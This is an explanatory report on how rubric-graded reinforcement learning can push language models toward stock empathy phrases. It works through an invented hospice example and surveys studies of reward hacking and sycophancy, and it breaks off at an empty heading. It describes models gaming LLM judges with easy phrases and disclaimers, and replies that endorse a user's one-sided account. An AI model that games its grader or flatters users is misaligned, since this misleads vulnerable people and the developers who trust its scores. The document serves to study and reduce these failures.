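# Formulaic empathy in language models trained and graded on emotional-support criteria

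## What do emotional-support criteria ask for?

Formulaic empathy is the expression of sympathy or understanding in set phrases that would suit almost anyone in distress. People use such phrases in condolence cards and at reception desks, and so do language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that more than one in eight American adolescents and young adults, and nearly a quarter of US adults, use these systems for mental health support.

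The set phrases may come partly from how developers train and test the models. A developer who wants a caring model has to turn that goal into criteria a grader can check. For emotional support, these criteria often include an item such as "acknowledges the user's feelings", and the sentence "your feelings are valid" is enough to satisfy it.

A language model first learns to continue text by training on a very large body of writing. Developers then shape its behavior, partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes several replies to the same message, a grader gives each one a score, called the reward, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. Over many thousands of messages, habits that tend to raise the score become more common in the model's writing, including habits that nobody intended.

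A simple program can grade mathematics or programming by comparing an answer with the correct one or running code against tests, but no comparable grader exists for comforting somebody. *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) assembles more than 10,000 rubrics for open-ended tasks of this kind. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria against which a grader scores a reply. The grader usually marks each criterion as met or not met, though some rubrics allow a range of scores. Training involves far more replies than people could read, so the grader is generally a second language model, called an LLM judge, which receives the message, the reply and the rubric and returns the marks. Reward hacking occurs when the trained model finds ways to raise its marks while its replies move away from the quality that the marks stand for.

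### One message, three replies

Suppose someone writes to a chatbot: "My dad went into hospice on Tuesday. My brother still hasn't visited, so I told him he's dead to me. I haven't slept since." Here are three replies a model might give (the message and replies are invented).

Reply A: "I'm so sorry you're going through this. It's completely understandable to feel overwhelmed, and your feelings are valid. I'm here for you."

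Reply B: "Your dad is dying and your brother hasn't come. Do you want to talk about your dad first, or about what you said to your brother?"

Reply C: "Of course you're furious. He abandoned your dad, and you were right to cut him off."

Reply A follows a template, a fixed order of moves (sorrow, reassurance, an offer of company) that recurs across replies even when the words differ. It consists entirely of stock phrases that would fit almost any sad message, whether about losing a job or a cat. Reply B is a situated reply, because its content depends on the user's circumstances and wouldn't make sense to anyone else. Reply C is an endorsement, because it accepts the user's account of the brother and approves of the break with him after hearing only one side.

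B has weaknesses too. It expresses no sorrow and doesn't mention the sleeplessness, and some people would find its opening brutal. C is as specific as B, so a developer who trained a model to stop using stock phrases could still end up with one that writes replies like C.

This report distinguishes five terms that people use interchangeably in everyday speech. Sympathy is sorrow on another person's behalf, as in "I'm so sorry." Empathy is an understanding of what the situation is like for the person, often with some sharing of the feeling; a grader who reads a model's reply can judge only how much of that understanding the text conveys. Acknowledgement shows that one has noticed what the person feels, as in "You sound furious with your brother." Validation tells the person that the feeling is understandable in the circumstances, as in "It makes sense that his absence makes you angry." Endorsement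 is agreement with the person's account of events, moral verdict or planned action, as in "He abandoned your dad." That reply may also be sycophancy, which is telling users what pleases them when the facts or their own interests call for something else. Whether it is depends on facts that the user's message leaves out, such as whether the brother is abroad or ill.

Researchers draw these lines in different places. In *I Understand How You Feel*, a study of validation in English and Japanese dialogue, Pang, Fu and colleagues (2026) first define validation narrowly, as acknowledging that a user's feelings make sense. They distinguish it from generic empathy and trace it to dialectical behaviour therapy, a form of psychotherapy that grades validation into levels and strongly emphasises timing and fit with the context. But they give the models under test a wider definition, which covers recognising,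 understanding and acknowledging other people's "emotional states, thoughts, and actions". Validation in this wider sense can include telling someone that cutting off a brother makes sense, which is already close to Reply C and commits the speaker to much more than saying that their anger makes sense.

### What developers say they want

*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the Model Spec as OpenAI's formal framework for model behaviour. In the version dated 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) asks for warmth in the form of "frank, genuine friendliness" and warns against sounding saccharine or "lapsing into therapy speak". It also discourages clichéd phrases and says the assistant should be a firm sounding board, willing to disagree with the user. This guidance all counts against Reply A.

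In the guidance on mental health, by contrast, support "begins by acknowledging the user's feelings", and OpenAI supplies sample wording, including "it's completely understandable to feel overwhelmed by the situation". That clause makes up most of Reply A's second sentence. It also appears verbatim in the sample answer for a user who says they have let everyone down and is thinking of suicide. In another sample answer, for a user who hates their body and asks how to starve in secret, the assistant says that "those feelings are valid" before it declines to go along with the plan.

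OpenAI offers these as examples rather than scripts. In the same passage, it tells the assistant to avoid unrealistic reassurance, not to pretend to know what the user is going through, and to help the user explore the experience. Predictable wording may also be an advantage in a crisis. Still, anyone writing a checklist from that passage would find acknowledgement much easier to turn into an item than exploration.

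A grader who looked only for an expression of sympathy would pass both the approved and the rejected reply in one of OpenAI's worked examples. The user's father died last year, and the user is still having a hard time and suspects that their friends are tired of hearing about it. Both replies open with "I'm so sorry to hear about the loss of your dad". The approved reply then addresses the loneliness of grieving while others seem to expect you to move on. The rejected one says that the friends probably are tired of hearing about it, and that the user can keep dwelling on it or move forward.

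Another example shows the difference between validation and endorsement. A teenager complains that their parents grounded them for coming home 15 minutes late. In the approved reply, the assistant agrees that this feels harsh, and OpenAI's note reads "Validates the user's feelings without undermining parental rules". In one rejected reply, the assistant calls the punishment lame and suggests sneaking out of the window.

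These quotations come from one version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company keeps changing. In December 2025, OpenAI announced a revision with new principles for users aged 13 to 17 (*Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*, 2025). Published aims also don't guarantee the behaviour. The Model Spec prohibits sycophancy, but an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, according to *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how closely models follow such documents.

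Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which the company uses to train its Claude models. It asks Claude to attend to a user's long-term flourishing as well as what the user wants at the moment. It lists flattery among the things that people commonly see as corrosive, and asks Claude to engage critically with speculative ideas instead of offering "empty validation". If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. Amanda Askell, the main author, told Axios in an interview that it is fine to say something hard to hear if it isn't harsh, because saying it can be a way of caring for the person (*How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"*, 2026).

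One example in the constitution is a person whose pet has died of a preventable illness that wasn't caught in time, and who asks whether they could have done something differently. Askell and colleagues suggest that Claude might point out that hindsight brings clarity the owner didn't have at the time, and that the grief reflects how much they cared. Saying that nothing could have helped would be easier, but may be false. The suggested reply is consoling and, as far as anyone can tell, true, and it depends on what the owner asked.

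Claude's constitution argues that if Claude learned to follow the rule "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics" even where it did not serve the person, Claude might come to see itself as the kind of entity that would sooner protect itself than meet the needs of the person in front of it. That self-image could then affect its behaviour in quite different settings. The constitution presents this as Anthropic's current understanding of how training generalises and reports no experiment for this rule. It does not discuss a rule such as "always acknowledge the feeling first", but if the argument is right about the first rule, it seems to apply to this one too.

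### What a grader checks

*SpecEval* places expressing empathy among the more subjective traits in OpenAI's document, in contrast to explicit safety constraints such as avoiding extremist content. A grader can't check directly for "genuine care", so to grade it at scale, someone has to choose an indicator, a feature of the text that usually accompanies it.

Huang and colleagues have a good reason for choosing simple indicators. They follow a principle of evaluative asymmetry, under which checking a reply should be substantially easier than writing one. Otherwise, an LLM judge would be no more reliable than the model it grades. But in emotional support, the features that are easy to check are superficial. Any judge can see whether a reply contains the word "overwhelmed", but to decide whether the reply recognises what is really troubling the person, the judge must first identify the problem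 itself, which is most of the work of writing a good reply.

Pang and colleagues wrote a rubric with five criteria for their LLM judge. Under "acknowledges feelings", the judge checks that the reply "names or mirrors the user's feelings". This criterion is presence-based, meaning that a reply earns credit for containing something. The safety criterion is absence-based, meaning that a reply earns credit for avoiding faults, in this case unsafe advice, overclaiming and breaches of boundaries. The other three criteria cover accurate reflection of the user's emotion and context, respectful language, and warmth.

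Different kinds of reply can meet the "names or mirrors" criterion. In one of the study's sample exchanges, a speaker said that some performers must practise a lot and that they themselves would be afraid of getting trampled. The human listener answered, "Me too, that would be terrible", which mirrors the fear without naming it. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, replied that it was understandable to feel worried about that. Both replies meet the criterion, but only the human's sounds like part of a conversation.

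Chi and colleagues use nine criteria. For each one, the LLM judge decides whether the behaviour is present in the reply and, if so, rates its strength from 1 to 4. Emotional validation is present when the reply "Names the user's feelings as understandable". Separate criteria cover whether the reply agrees with the user's explanation of what happened and whether it agrees with the user's framing of other people. Telling Reply C from Reply A requires this separation, because a single item for "supportive" could easily credit both.

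Both of these rubrics are for measuring replies, and a team can measure a behaviour without wanting more of it. Chi and colleagues, for example, do not treat endorsement as an achievement. Huang and colleagues use theirs for training, and their rubric for creative and empathetic tasks requires far more judgement than a simple indicator. Its criterion for connection with the user covers how authentic the reply's persona is and its "attunement to the user's underlying emotional state". The judge must also treat a reply as deficient if it lacks "bespoke adaptation to the user's unique context", and Reply A would fare badly under that instruction. But the judge then has to decide what attunement looks like, which removes much of the evaluative asymmetry. People find such judgements hard as well. In Pang and colleagues' study, human raters agreed much better on whether a reply was validating at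 all than on how good it was.

Read literally, the criterion "names or mirrors the user's feelings" favors hospice replies A and C over B. A meets it with "overwhelmed", a word the user never used, and C meets it with "furious", which is probably more accurate. B names no feeling, so a strict judge would rank it last on this criterion, even though it responds most closely to the message. The criterion for accurate reflection favors B, which gets the circumstances right. A mentions none of them, and C describes a brother who has not yet visited as having abandoned his father. The overall ranking depends on the weights and on how literally the judge reads each criterion.

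### Advice that began with people

Pang and colleagues base their rubric on two memory aids from clinical communication, NURSE and OARS. NURSE is a guide for doctors and nurses whose patients show strong emotion, particularly in serious illness. The letters stand for naming the emotion, expressing understanding, showing respect, offering support and exploring further. OARS comes from motivational interviewing, a counselling method that William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed to help people change habits such as heavy drinking. It stands for open questions, affirmations, reflective listening and summaries.

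For people, this is good advice. When a patient starts to cry over a scan result, a doctor will often offer more facts about the scan, but a frightened patient takes in very little of them. NURSE gives the doctor a better way to respond. Naming the emotion also gives the patient a guess to correct. If a palliative-care nurse says to the person in the example, "You sound angry with your brother", the answer might be, "No, I'm scared I'll be the only one there when it happens", and they can then talk about that fear. There is also some evidence for validation. Pang and colleagues cite studies in which it helped people with chronic pain and encouraged young people to stick with mental-health treatment.

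But a nurse using these aids has seen the person's face and will hear the answer, so the phrase helps her voice something she has already noticed, whereas an LLM judge is given only the phrase. The E in NURSE stands for exploring and the O in OARS for open questions, yet none of the five criteria gives credit for asking the person anything. That is reasonable for Pang and colleagues, who wanted to test single validating remarks. A developer who used the list to train a chatbot for whole conversations, however, would be rewarding the first step of a clinical technique and leaving out the step where clinicians find out whether they have understood the person correctly.

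Reply A can still be the right thing to say. Someone who writes at four in the morning and doesn't want to answer questions may take more comfort from "I'm so sorry" than from B's choice of topics, and mourners at a funeral say much the same words to one another without anyone minding. The problem is saying it to everyone, which an LLM judge with this kind of rubric can't detect because it grades one reply at a time. Given only the hospice message and Reply A, it marks the criterion as met because the reply names a feeling in a kind sentence.

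## How can rewarding "acknowledges the user's feelings" produce stock phrases?

Reinforcement learning needs a single number for each reply, so the training program has to combine the LLM judge's marks into one. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, set out a formula for this. Each criterion carries a weight, positive for something a reply should do and negative for a fault. The reward is:

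(weights of positive criteria met + weights of negative criteria avoided) ÷ (sum of all weights, ignoring minus signs)

It always lies between 0 and 1. For the hospice message, a developer might write the four criteria in the table below. The weights and replies are invented. Reply A consists of stock phrases, B asks what the user wants to talk about first, and C approves of the break with the brother.

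| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges the user's feelings | 5 | met | not met | met |
| Validates them | 3 | met | not met | met |
| Offers support | 3 | met | not met | not met |
| Responds to the conflict with the brother | 4 | not met | met | met |
| **Reward** | | **11/15** | **4/15** | **12/15** |

These marks assume a judge who reads the criteria literally. A more generous judge might count B's question as an offer of support, which would raise B's score to 7/15, still well below A's.

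None of the three replies gets full marks, but adding one sentence to Reply A, "It must hurt that your brother hasn't visited", would bring it to 15/15. Putting A's sentences in front of B's would also earn full marks. A model trained on this rubric could therefore learn to say something specific, but nothing in the rubric would lead it to drop the stock opening, which earns 11 points by itself. It would probably learn a template with a gap for one detail from the user's message.

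### From a score to a habit

All the reinforcement-learning experiments in this section use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes how this algorithm compares a group of replies to the same message, 16 in the paper's experiments. To calculate each reply's advantage, GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from the reply's reward, then divides the difference by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

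Suppose the model answers the hospice message four times, twice with A and twice with B. Each A earns a reward of 11/15 and each B earns 4/15, so the average is 7.5/15. Every reply is 3.5/15 from the average, which is therefore the standard deviation. Each A gets an advantage of +1 and each B gets −1. If the group had been one A, one B and one C, the advantages would have been about +0.56, −1.40 and +0.84, so training would push the model towards both stock phrases and endorsement.

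When a group contains only A and B replies, the division makes the size of the gap between their scores irrelevant. If a developer cut the weight for acknowledgement from 5 to 1, A would still score higher, by 7/11 to 4/11, and the advantages for two As and two Bs would still be +1 and −1. The weights do matter in larger and more varied groups, but even a small reward for acknowledgement can decide the outcome when the replies are otherwise equally good.

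Once every reply in the group contains the phrase, the criterion stops reinforcing it. The criterion then adds the same amount to each reward, and subtracting the average cancels that amount. But training doesn't discourage the phrase either, since the rubric never rewards a reply for leaving it out.

A stock phrase can earn points on almost every sad message in training, whereas a sentence about a brother who hasn't visited a hospice earns them on only one. Yang and colleagues make the same argument about generic criteria such as "well-organized". A model that opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary always satisfies that criterion, whatever the summary contains, so training reinforces the shortcut "on every prompt at once".

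A model could also learn a general habit of picking out what is particular about each message, which would collect the points for the brother here and the equivalent points elsewhere. Developers presumably hope for this, but it is much harder to learn than a stock sentence. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) notes that when the reward is a weighted sum, each criterion adds a fixed number of points however difficult it is to meet. If the weights are equal, a correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care adds as much as a reminder to drink water, which any model can produce. This argument is about how the reward is calculated and doesn't prove that training will find the easy option, which is why the experiments below matter.

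### How large would a penalty have to be?

The developer could penalize this fault by adding a negative criterion, "would fit almost any sad message", with weight w. Reply A has the fault and B avoids it, so B gets 4 + w points and A gets 11. B beats A only if w exceeds 7, which is more than the weight of any positive criterion in the rubric.

C avoids the fault as well. With w at 8, A scores 11/23, B scores 12/23 and C scores 20/23. The developer has made stock phrases unprofitable and endorsement very profitable. Holding C back takes a second negative criterion, "takes a side on facts only the user has reported", with weight v. The points are then:

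- Reply A: 11 + v
- Reply B: 4 + w + v
- Reply C: 12 + w

B, the situated reply, beats C only if v exceeds 8. With w at 8 and v at 9, B scores 21 points out of 32 and the other two score 20 each. At those weights, penalties make up more than half the rubric's total weight.

Even then, A's sentences followed by B's would outscore B alone. The combined reply would get full marks because, as a whole, it wouldn't fit any other message. To remove the stock opening, the developer would have to penalise every sentence that could fit any message, including a well-placed "I'm so sorry".

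### Evidence from medical and science questions

The rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues studied put far less weight on faults. They had a language model sort 12,956 criteria from the rubrics for 500 prompts. Presence-based criteria held 90.2% of the weight and absence-based criteria 8.6%, with the rest unclassified. At that ratio, the 15 points for positive criteria in the hospice rubric would come with about 1.4 points of penalties. HealthBench, a test of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, is more balanced, at 76.1% to 22.5%, but its ratio would still give only about 4.4 points of penalties. The imbalance is understandable, because it's much easier to list the facts and disclaimers an answer should contain than all the ways it can mislead or ramble.

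To test such rubrics in training, Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, on about 12,500 medical prompts or about 19,800 science prompts. In each field they trained it once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the same replies with the same rubrics. The panel's grades weren't used in training, so if the training judge's reward rose without a matching rise in the panel's grades, that was a sign of reward hacking.

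This design separates two kinds of failure. In the first, the judge misapplies the rubric. At regular checkpoints, Mahmoud and colleagues measured what proportion of the model's newly earned rubric credits all three panel members rejected. Under the weak judge, this proportion rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Two larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed a similar rise under the weak judge in medicine.

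The second kind of failure is more relevant here because it can occur even when the judge applies the rubric correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with the strong judge to the same model before training. Three judge models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Their length also grew from about 2,100 characters to about 5,800.

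The judges without the rubric were instructed to score conciseness, among other things, and to pay special attention to factual errors, which probably made them harsher on long answers. Someone who wanted a thorough answer might have agreed with the rubric more often. Still, a preference for brevity would not easily explain the lower scores for correctness and relevance.

Safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a healthcare provider before doing anything, are the closest thing to a stock phrase in these data. They suit almost any medical question, much as "your feelings are valid" suits almost any sad message. Criteria requiring a disclaimer made up only 8.4% of the weight, but the proportion met rose from 25.6% to 60.4%, the largest rise of any category. For criteria requiring a specific factual statement, which made up 49.4% of the weight, the proportion met rose by only 12.5 percentage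 points. This pattern is consistent with training favouring statements that are easy to produce and fit many questions.

Other figures fit less well. On HealthBench, disclaimer criteria rose by 10.8 points, almost exactly as much as criteria that asked for lists of items. A criterion about acknowledging feelings would probably belong with style and communication, which rose by only 5.7 points in the main data, though from a fairly high 54.2%.

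None of the prompts were requests for emotional support. Mahmoud and colleagues also call the link between presence-based criteria and worse answers correlational, because the two rose together during training but the team did not vary the balance of criteria to see whether answer quality would change. They ran each configuration once. The study does show that, on medical questions, a model's score on a correctly applied rubric can keep rising while capable judges like its answers less.

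### How quickly does a model find a reassuring phrase?

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) manipulated the reward, in one case to favor something very close to a stock phrase. Their test environment, CHERRL, starts with an ordinary LLM judge and adds a known bias. A second judge checks the reply for one feature and, if it is present, adds 0.5 to a reward that otherwise runs from 0 to 1. The program records the two parts separately, so the researchers can see when the model begins to exploit the bonus.

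One of the biases rewards what Wang and colleagues call blessing phrases, which in their medical run meant polite or reassuring closings. Qwen3-4B was exploiting this bias by step 68 of training on HealthBench, earlier than in any other run. A bonus for particular words led to "feel free" closings by step 91, while a bonus for self-praise took until step 460. Training with the unbiased judge raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. Training with the bonus for reassuring closings raised it to only 43.2, nearly eliminating the benefit.

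The reassuring closing was easy for the model to find because, unlike self-praise, it didn't conflict with the ordinary part of the reward. Wang and colleagues compared how often each feature appeared in successful and unsuccessful replies during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation had begun. On HealthBench, reassuring closings were about equally common in both (an odds ratio of 1.02), while self-praise was rarer in the successful replies (0.57). In all six runs where exploitation occurred, the more strongly a feature was associated with good answers within a dataset, the sooner the model exploited it.

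In another run, on a dataset of instruction-following tasks, the model never exploited the tone bias. Wang and colleagues suspect that polite closings were so rare in those replies that the model seldom received the bonus, since GRPO can only reinforce a phrase that some reply in the group already contains.

Emotional support looks like the first situation, because supportive replies, including good ones, often express sympathy before any such training. The reward is also larger. In the hospice rubric, the three criteria that A's stock phrases satisfy are worth 11/15 of the reward, or about 0.73, compared with CHERRL's bonus of 0.5. Wang and colleagues found that exploitation began earlier with larger bonuses. For the "feel free" bias, it began at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3 and at step 70 with a bonus of 1. These results suggest that a model would pick up rewarded sympathy early, but this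 prediction is based on one small model answering medical questions. Experiments that reward empathy directly are a better test.

### Would a stricter judge help?

In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the strong judge greatly reduced the fall in overall quality, from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. For a criterion about acknowledging feelings, however, a stricter judge may make templates more common. This is an inference from how the judges fail, and none of these experiments tests it.

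Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 mistaken credits by cause and found that 34.6% involved a judge treating something implicit as though the reply had stated it. Refusing this kind of credit is an improvement for medical facts, because a reply should state a drug's dose if a criterion requires it. Acknowledgement is different, because a reply can show understanding without naming a feeling, as B does.

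A lenient judge might therefore give Reply B the 5 points for acknowledgement, and perhaps also the 3 for support, since B offers to talk. B would then score 12/15, above A's 11/15. A strict judge would award neither, leaving B at 4/15. In a group of two As and two Bs, switching from the lenient judge to the strict one would change B's advantage from +1 to −1, and the model would learn to state the feeling explicitly.

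But lenient grading also helps templates. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) took 1,000 medical replies that had earned credit and had another model delete the content a criterion required, leaving the generic statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. A judge this lenient might accept "I'm so sorry you're going through this" as a response to the conflict with the brother and give Reply A full marks.

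So strictness would help with the criterion about the brother and hurt with the criterion about feelings. The wording of the criterion may matter more than the judge. Fan and Yoon note that a reply can meet the criterion "considers the patient's location" by remarking that guidelines differ between regions, so they propose the clearer "asks for the patient's location". Clarifying "acknowledges the user's feelings" in the same way would naturally produce "names the user's feelings", which stock phrases do very well. A more useful criterion would require the reply to refer to something the user said, such as the brother's absence, but someone would have to write a separate one for every message.

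Fan and Yoon's remedy partly does this. They pair each training prompt with a version that changes one relevant fact, and give credit only for content that the reply contains and can support. This raised scores on the hard part of HealthBench by 2.46 to 3.19 points. The second version of the hospice message might have a brother who visits every day. Reply A would work equally well for both versions, so the method would help only if the rubrics contained criteria that depend on the brother.

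### Dropping criteria at random

Yang and colleagues address this by making the reward less predictable. At each training step, they remove a random fraction of the criteria and compute the reward from the rest. They score all the replies in a group on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison stays fair, but a shortcut that satisfies one criterion no longer raises the reward every time.

The researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the models' replies on a separate benchmark. Without dropout, the stronger judge's scores rose and then fell, while the training judge's scores kept climbing. With half the criteria dropped at each step, the largest model's average late in training was 30.1 instead of 28.2 on medical questions and 57.4 instead of 50.4 on science questions. The largest gain on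 medical questions at any model size was 3 points.

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On science questions, the largest model's score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. Dropping 60% of the criteria made the medical results slightly worse than dropping none, probably because too little of the rubric remained. Most of these comparisons use a single run per setting.

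Some evidence suggests that the method works against templates in particular. Late in training, the model without dropout wrote replies that consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, while the models with dropout wrote more varied text. Yang and colleagues suggest that dropout discourages shortcuts by making them unreliable, but they call this an intuition, not an established mechanism.

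The hospice rubric shows a limitation of dropping criteria at random. Suppose each of the four criteria has an even chance of being kept, which gives 16 equally likely combinations. A beats B in 12 of them. B wins in only three, which keep the criterion about the brother but drop the one about acknowledgement and at least one of the other two. The remaining combination has no criteria. Yang and colleagues' actual procedure always keeps at least three criteria, so with a rubric this short, A would win every time. Their mathematics would lead one to expect this. Before the division by the standard deviation, dropout adds noise and rescales the average difference between two replies, but it doesn't change which reply scores higher on average.

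"Acknowledges feelings", "validates them" and "offers support" are nearly the same criterion, since the same few stock phrases satisfy all three. Yang and colleagues have a second version of their method for such cases, which groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together. It improved the stronger judge's scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. If the three hospice criteria formed one such group, A would win in two combinations out of four and B in one. This improves B's odds, but a developer who noticed the repetition could also delete two of the criteria.

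Yang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to the criteria on which the replies in a group differed most. This did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged, averaging 27.0 on medical questions compared with 28.2. They suggest that it increased the pressure to satisfy the criteria the model was learning to game.

### Requiring criteria to hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem to weighted sums, which let a reply that misses the most important criterion make up the points by meeting several unimportant ones. The proposed alternative, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups and rewrites each group as a short description of what a good answer achieves. A reply earns credit for a group only if it satisfies the whole description. Each description also ends with a failure clause, which names a fault that cancels the group's credit regardless of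 what else the reply contains.

The main experiment trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts and measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each case. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether an emergency referral is clear or buried in text. Ordinary training with a weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The resulting model answered the prompt "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

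With ProRubric, coverage reached 35.0. Appropriateness reached 36.8, which is 10.8 points better than with the weighted sum but still far below the untrained model's 54.1. A plausible cause of the remaining loss is that ProRubric still adds up its group scores, so a reply can make up for failing one group by satisfying another, and the trained model's answers were still about three times as long as the untrained model's.

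Several variations help isolate the role of addition. Grouping the original criteria without rewriting them gave an appropriateness of 34.9. Having the judge read the whole checklist and return one overall mark gave 36.7, about the same as ProRubric. Making the answers 42% shorter gave only 27.1, so length alone doesn't explain the loss of appropriateness, and changing the weights gave 25.3. An LLM judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gave all of these scores, and it agreed with physicians slightly less than they agreed with one another.

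In another test from the same study, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the reward changed. Under the weighted sum, naming a relevant item without saying anything about it raised the reward by 7.3 points on a 100-point scale, while deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9. Under ProRubric, naming an item raised the reward by 2.2 points. "It's completely understandable to feel overwhelmed" is similar because it names a feeling and says nothing more about it.

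Medicine may be an unusually bad case. Training on a weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine but by only 7.1 in general dialogue, and raised it by 16.0 in creative and other writing tasks. In dialogue, two LLM judges that saw no rubric preferred the trained model to the untrained one, one of them only narrowly. Emotional support has something in common with both dialogue and writing, so training on a weighted sum may not damage it as badly as it damaged medical advice.

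Joint requirements alone would make B's position worse under the hospice rubric. Suppose one group contains "acknowledges feelings" and "responds to the conflict", with 9 points, and the other contains "validates" and "offers support", with 6. A gets 6/15 and C gets 9/15. B gets nothing, because its response to the conflict no longer counts without a named feeling. Failure clauses against generic replies and against taking sides would reduce A and C to zero too. All three replies would then have the same reward, so comparing them would give GRPO no training signal. The highest-scoring reply would still be one that names the feeling, validates it, offers support and mentions the brother.

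B would need the rewritten criteria to get credit. ProRubric's instructions require descriptions that a judge can apply only by "reading and understanding the whole answer", and forbid lists of things to mention. A description such as "shows the user that the reply has grasped both the father's dying and the quarrel" could give B credit for what it implies. In medicine, ProRubric scored only about 2 points higher than grouping the criteria in their original wording. In science, where the criteria require real reasoning, it recovered 7.5 points, while methods that kept the criteria separate or kept their original wording recovered 3.2 at most.

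## How formulaic are models' supportive replies, and do people mind?

If training makes a model favor a few ways of expressing sympathy in response to every sad message, its replies to different people should start to look alike. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) compared 3,265 replies from six language models with 1,290 written by people. They examined only the finished replies, so their results can't show how the models came to write formulaic ones.

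### Ten tactics

The researchers divided the replies into ten tactics, each defined narrowly enough for a reader to mark the exact words that carry it out. Seven of them appear in the pattern they found, where each has a letter:

- X, emotional expression: "I'm so sorry to hear that"
- V, validation: "You're not overreacting"
- P, paraphrasing: "I'm hearing that you feel overwhelmed"
- A, advice: suggesting something the person could do
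- I, information: a fact or a resource, such as a helpline
- E, empowerment: "You are going to get through this"
- R, reappraisal: "that was out of your control"

The other three are questioning, self-disclosure ("I've had that happen to me before too") and assistance (an offer of personal help). Validation here is a broad category that includes remarks such as "I hear you" and "That's hard".

In the first of two studies, 27 freelance writers with degrees in psychology or a related field wrote 290 replies to Reddit posts. GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 each replied to 101 posts, and human annotators marked the tactics in the replies. The second study used 1,000 posts and three newer models, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3. The human reply for each post was its top-voted comment of at least 100 words, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked the tactics.

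In both studies, at least 95% of every model's replies included paraphrasing, and 89% to 96% included validation. The psychology-trained writers paraphrased in 91% of their replies, and the tactics that were common among people were also common among models. The models seem to have learned ordinary human habits and to use them in almost every reply.

The models rarely or never did some things that people do. In the first study, 0.9% to 10.9% of replies contained questions, depending on the model, and 0% to 10.9% contained offers of help. No model in that study disclosed an experience of its own, but 17.2% of the psychology-trained writers' replies and 68.2% of the Reddit comments included a personal experience.

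### The pattern, and one reply that fits it

To describe the order of the tactics, Gueorguieva and colleagues used regular expressions, a notation that programmers use to search text. They wrote each reply as a string of letters, counting consecutive uses of the same tactic once, and then looked for a pattern that fitted many strings. The longest version is:

`^X?[PV]+[XE]?[AIP]+[VXER]+[AIP]+[VXER]+[AIP]+`

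The `^` marks the start of the reply. Square brackets mean "any one of these letters", `+` means "one or more times", and `?` means "once or not at all". So `[PV]+` matches P, V, PV or VPVP. A shorter reply also matches if it stops at the end of any block from the first `[AIP]+` onwards.

The paper's worked example is a reply from GPT-4 Turbo to someone whose rage at a video game had led to self-harm.

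| Part of the pattern | What GPT-4 Turbo wrote |
|---|---|
| `^X?` | "I'm really sorry to hear that" |
| `[PV]+` | A restatement of the rage, then "It's understandable to feel passionate" |
| `[XE]?` | "but it's concerning that" |
| `[AIP]+` | A restatement of the extreme reactions and the self-harm |
| `[VXER]+` | Praise for recognising the problem as "an important first step" |
| `[AIP]+` | Time limits, breathing exercises, physical activity and positive self-talk, with reasons |
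| `[VXER]+` | A reminder that it's only a game and everyone has bad luck |
| `[AIP]+` | Talking to a trusted person and seeing a therapist |

The pattern covers 80.8% of the reply because the closing lines, which include "You're not alone in this", fall outside it.

The next table gives the results for all the writers. "Covered" is the average share of a matching reply that the pattern accounts for.

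| Writer | Replies that match | Covered |
|---|---|---|
| **First study** | | |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 83.2% | 84.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 85.1% | 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 90.1% | 92.1% |
| Psychology-trained writers | 40.3% | 81.7% |
| **Second study** | | |
| GPT-4o | 68.9% | 87.7% |
| Llama 3.3 | 82.9% | 91.3% |
| Qwen3 | 59.9% | 81.1% |
| Reddit commenters | 6.4% | 90.3% |

### How much the match rates show

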